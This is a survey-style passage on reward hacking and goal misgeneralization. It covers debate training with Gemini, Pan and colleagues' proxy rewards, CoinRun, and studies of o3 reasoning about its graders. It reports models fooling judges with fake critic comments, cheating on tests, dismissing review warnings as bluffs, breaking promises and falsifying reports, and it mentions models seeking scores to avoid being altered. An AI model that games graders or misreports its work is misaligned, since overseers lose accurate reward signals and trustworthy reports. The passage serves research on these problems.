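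*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger training experiment at Google DeepMind. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were correct. In the debate version, the same Gemini 2.5 Flash model also learned to act as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The model's reward as solver was the share of votes in the solution's favour, and its reward as critic was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

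| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read the critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using known answers. More importantly, the critic kept accuracy near its peak late in training, which helps developers who don't know the right answers and so can't tell when to stop. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. It inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution.

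Training did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded. It had learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. With no length limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge.

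In a separate test, a critic received reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by the known answers. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Persuading this judge of the truth was evidently not easy, perhaps because its verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report the same mixture of results on easier mathematics problems, with smaller models and a single training run for each method. With a weak judge, debate made the proposer more accurate than training without a critic did. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the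 solution and then attacked it in its final statement, to which the proposer could not reply. The proposer kept improving even though the game rewarded the critic for dishonesty, presumably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 objections to each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favourite solutions lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the critic's most effective objections brought no clear further gain. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic was no better than none. A long training run could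 produce a proposer that beats a fixed critic, and Arcadia Alignment's selection may have been too mild to do so.

The judge's abilities also limit what debate can achieve. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of untrained debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate raised the judge's score (the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers) by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less for itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. People may be better judges in this respect. *Humans Correct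 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result in its title for debaters who had to defend an assigned position and could not concede.

None of these experiments tests the remedies for obfuscated arguments, because the debaters argued about whole solutions rather than repeatedly splitting claims into smaller parts. Guan and Hou (2026) did try to train a prover and an estimator in *When Debate Fails*, using questions about long passages of text. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and replaced the human judge with stronger language models. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, the parts of a claim had little to do with the claim itself, and the estimator gave them probabilities near 50%.

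Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the theory's incentives don't suit gradient-based training and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the estimator was trained on a Brier score instead of the theorem's payoffs. A prover that can't split a claim into relevant parts also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The experiment shows how much a model must be able to do before the incentives can affect it, but it didn't test whether a trained estimator can withstand an obfuscated argument.

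## Agents that learn something other than their reward

Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to object to nearly everything because that earned more reward than conceding. Researchers call this reward misspecification, where the reward is a flawed stand-in for what the designer wants and the learner scores well by doing something else. The models that gave deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence also scored well without doing what their designers wanted.

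Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is exactly right. The agent learns a rule that matched the reward during training, and keeps following it in new settings where the two differ. It then scores badly even by the reward it was trained on, whereas an agent with a misspecified reward scores well but fails at the designer's real aim.

### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the designer's real aim. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising an agent's average score on it can never lower the agent's average score on the true reward. They show that designers usually can't get such a proxy by leaving terms out of the true reward or by ignoring small differences between outcomes. Most proxies are therefore exploitable, and an agent's abilities affect whether it finds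 a way to exploit them.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did an early systematic study of misspecified rewards, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations, trained agents on them, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

In one simulation, the agent controls a car that has to join a busy highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the reward measures average speed. Suppose nine cars are driving at 100 km/h, a tenth is waiting on the ramp, and letting it in would slow all ten to 80 km/h. Keeping the tenth car stopped on the ramp gives a higher average speed, 90 km/h, but that car never completes its commute. Agents with small networks joined the highway, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp.

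| Simulation | True aim | Proxy reward | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Short commutes | Average speed | Keeps a car from joining |
| Epidemic | Health, economy and political support | Health and economy only | Imposes restrictions before the public sees much illness |
| Diabetes | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk | Lowers the risk but gives more insulin, at a higher total cost |
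| River game | Points | Surviving with few shots | Survives longer and scores more points |

For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those cases the decline was sudden because agents above a certain size switched strategies, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. More training, finer control and better information could also lower the true reward, though Pan and colleagues tested each in only one simulation.

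A proxy can be unsafe even if it usually tracks the true reward. In most of Pan and colleagues' simulations, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for fully trained agents that exploited the difference between them. They also tried to detect such agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

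These results don't show that capable agents always exploit their rewards. Four proxies did no harm, and in the river game larger networks mostly improved the true score. In the epidemic and diabetes simulations, the agents were better at achieving what the reward measured without finding a trick, but the reward left out a cost.

The error in a reward can also be tiny. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the designer adds a small reward for a useful step towards the goal. Reaching the goal earns far more, but a long stretch with little reward follows. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the intermediate step forever.

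### Language models and imperfect graders

Developers often train language models with rewards from an automatic check, such as tests for a computer program, or from another model that grades the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with graders of different quality. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. In training with the weaker grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a language model's reward rose while its answers became less correct. A correction based on audits of the check reversed this.

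Researchers disagree about how often training makes such problems worse. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some studies find that models tolerate errors in up to 20% of checks and that any exploitation comes from the model's earlier training. Others find that reinforcement learning amplifies even rare exploits. The paper's own experiments help explain this disagreement. Exploitation grew more when the same kind of wrong answer was rewarded on many prompts, because an update on one prompt made that answer more likely on the others. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each prompt. Whether exploitation rose or fell overall also depended on the size of the training steps.

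Exploitation doesn't simply increase with ability. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tools and counts how often they take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never took one. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and took one in 0.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model with less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this comparison as suggestive evidence about the effect of training in one family of models, and does not infer a general effect of scale.

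Newer models still cheat on their tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Learned cheating can also spread to other behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that models that had learned to exploit their training rewards became more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations. A partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to permit the shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions instead of learning to ignore them, although undesirable behaviour can still spread.

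Anthropic's persona selection model offers one possible explanation. It treats a language model as an author who can write many characters, including the AI assistant. If so, rewarding a forbidden shortcut may make the model more likely to write a character who cheats, and such a character would probably misbehave elsewhere too. Taking a shortcut that the instructions permit is weaker evidence that the character cheats.

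In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports running some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on a version of its o3 model from before safety training and finding no misaligned behaviour. But that model had rarely succeeded in exploiting its training rewards, so the result doesn't rule out that learned cheating would spread to other behaviour.

### When skill makes bluffing less profitable

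A model that is better at the honest task may have less to gain from cheating. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards that give points for one verdict without checking it. Suppose a model reviews programs. Calling a program correct earns 1 point without a check, because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Calling it buggy earns r points, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program really fails. When a program is buggy, the model can still earn 1 point by calling it correct. If it instead looks for a failing input and finds one with probability p, it earns p × r points on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when p × r is greater than 1.

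Bottman and Oblomkov tested this mostly on logic puzzles with the same structure, using a model with 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, 77% of honest attempts succeeded at the start and r was about 1.23, so honest attempts averaged 0.95 points, slightly less than bluffing. The model began almost completely honest, but training soon pushed the share of honest verdicts down to between 6% and 48%. The remaining honest attempts became more accurate, and once 86–87% of them succeeded, they averaged about 1.06 points. By the end of training, the model gave honest verdicts on 68–85% of the puzzles in all four runs.

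In a control condition, the program rewarded each honest verdict with 77% probability, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving did not raise it, and the model ended up bluffing in every run. Improvement can also come too late, as when honesty initially earned only 0.80 points and bluffs replaced honest attempts before the model became good enough at honest verdicts.

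Training changed the bluffing models' answers much more than it changed how well their internal activity distinguished statements that followed from the given facts from those that did not. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of statement using this activity. After the collapse, the classifier still ranked a random pair, one of each kind, correctly 92–99% of the time.

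Raising the reward for honesty works only up to a point, because the model can start giving the highly rewarded verdict in the wrong cases. When honest bug reports initially earned three times the reward of a bluff, two code-reviewing models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. A better approach is to reward honest attempts generously at first and reduce the reward once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, a model first trained only on a reward for verified answers stayed at least 67% honest after the reduction. The same model without that training fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%.

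This result seems to reverse Pan and colleagues' finding because the two studies increased different abilities. Larger networks let Pan and colleagues' agents find strategies that raised the proxy at the expense of the true aim. The puzzle-solving model became better at the behaviour its designers wanted, which raised the reward from honesty and left the reward from bluffing unchanged.

The same comparison suggests that models will cheat most when an honest attempt is least likely to succeed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly all the leading coding models it tested tried to find answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. The researchers had tried to put the answers out of reach, and they interpret the attempts as a habit from earlier training in which answers were available. If they are right, the habit persisted after the conditions that rewarded it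 were gone, as happens in goal misgeneralization.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

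A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that its agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. But an agent that ignored the coin ran into it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward could not have prevented this, because on every training level "go to the coin" and "go right" required the same moves and earned the same 10 points. Like the worker whose tax bills seemed to confirm a flat rate, the agent got no evidence against its rule, and more levels of the same kind would not have provided any. It learned whichever rule was easier for its network to pick up.

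Training on levels where the two rules earn different amounts can correct the error. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error, and that more variation reduced it further. With only 2% of levels changed, the two rules would still earn nearly the same average score. If an agent that always runs right hits 55% of displaced coins by accident, it would average 9.91 points per level, compared with 10 for an agent that seeks the coin. But on the levels where it misses, it earns nothing and the coin-seeking agent earns 10 points, so those levels provide a clear training signal.

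In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them in any part of it. Agents in a maze game needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues first trained them to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and these agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area near the corner.

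Parts of the same agent can learn different wrong rules. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward to guide training. The critic gave high values to positions beside the wall at the end of a level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it, away from the positions with the critic's highest values, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

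Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which rule is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if the designer cared about lines rather than yellow things.

### Does training make agents pursue reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that those computations need not represent reward. The CoinRun result fits this argument, since the agent earned points only for coins but did not learn to pursue either coins or points.

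Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without task completion over task completion without reward. A model that exploits its tests may not meet this definition, because it may be trying to pass the tests rather than to receive reward. In a comment posted as TurnTrout, Turner objects to comparing such models to people who cheat for money, because people already want money when someone offers it, whereas reward simply changes the model.

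Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. An agent that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction does pursue reward, or at least its prediction of it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the view that training strengthens computations and examines which ones will gain influence. Suppose a coding model faces 100 tests, 4 of which are wrong. A model that tries to write a correct program passes 96, while one that tries to pass the tests can pass all 100. If the model tries both strategies often enough during training, the second will be strengthened at the expense of the first, which is the one the developer wanted.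 Over many tasks, the model could therefore come to act as if it pursued reward, regardless of its internal workings.

Several motives could produce this behaviour. A model might want a high score for its own sake, or it might have some long-term aim and seek high scores so that developers will deploy it and not alter it. It might also have a set of habits, each suited to one kind of task. All three could earn the highest possible reward in training, as both rules did in CoinRun, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Developers can to some extent steer a model that wants high scores by changing what earns them, but a model with a long-term aim may cooperate only until it has a better way to achieve that aim.

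The essay argues that as training becomes more varied, it will tend to favor a general motive over a patchwork of habits, because a general motive also works on unfamiliar tasks. But it doesn't predict that models will end up with whichever motive earns the most reward. Current models still behave much as their pretraining would suggest, probably in part because they never tried some of the exploits that would have earned more reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the argument leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives.

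Much of this dispute is about what counts as pursuing reward. Turner and proponents of the selection argument agree that reward strengthens computations, and that a model can score highly without thinking about reward. The empirical question is whether training strengthens computations that involve thinking about graders. This was hardly possible in CoinRun, where the agent knew nothing about how the researchers trained it, but a language model has read about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

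### Models that reason about their graders

OpenAI studied versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded or monitored. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which it said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

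Whether a model writes about graders doesn't reliably show whether thoughts about them affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed and measured how its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one programming style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy used the style that the grader rewarded in that copy's documents, the model was following the grader.

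Contradicting the users' preference was essential because, when Højmark and colleagues changed only the models' belief about what one party wanted, the models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please the user.

They applied this method to four versions of o3 from before safety training, using the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as alternatives to the grader's. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, so generally better memory of the documents is unlikely to explain the trend. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the other two.

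Training a model to exploit its rewards had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is good evidence that information about graders can affect a model's behaviour and its score.

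None of this shows that the models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because a model can choose the grader's favourite programming style and still do the task. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer. Its prompts contained instructions to give one answer and a hint that a different answer would earn reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when warned that people would review its reasoning, because it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

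Even this behaviour doesn't reveal the model's motive. One commenter on these results argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not cheat so openly. A researcher who had worked on the experiments replied that the model might have had little reason to hide, since its training so far had not penalised looking misaligned. The researcher said of the motive that "we can't tell what it is".

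### Does understanding the reward make a model more honest?

Højmark and colleagues also tested how beliefs about the grader affect honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. Some copies of the model had learned from the invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

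| What the model believed the grader rewards | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version was less honest than the early one when it believed dishonesty would be rewarded, and more honest when it believed honesty would be. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent, so the percentages don't show how often the original models would break a promise. But in a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap in honesty between the two beliefs was again much wider in the late version.

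Greater sensitivity to the reward thus strengthened both good and bad incentives. If the grader is reliable, a more sensitive model could be more honest than a less sensitive one, but it would also be better at finding any kinds of dishonesty the grader misses. The result also depends on what the model believes about the grader. Those beliefs may be wrong, and there may be no grader checking the model's answers once people are using it.

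Varying the training tasks worked in CoinRun but is unlikely to work here. Moving the coin exposed the agents that had learned to run right, because that rule then earned less reward. But a model that correctly works out what each grader wants will earn a high reward on every new training task, so adding more varied tasks creates no incentive for it to change. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising such a model for bad behaviour may only teach it that this particular behaviour goes unrewarded.

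Safety training reduced o3's dishonest actions in the test with the falsified report from 95.2% of responses to 0.7%, and its explicit reasoning about grading or oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. In another test, which gave the model an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the model in the first test learned to be honest for its own sake or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.
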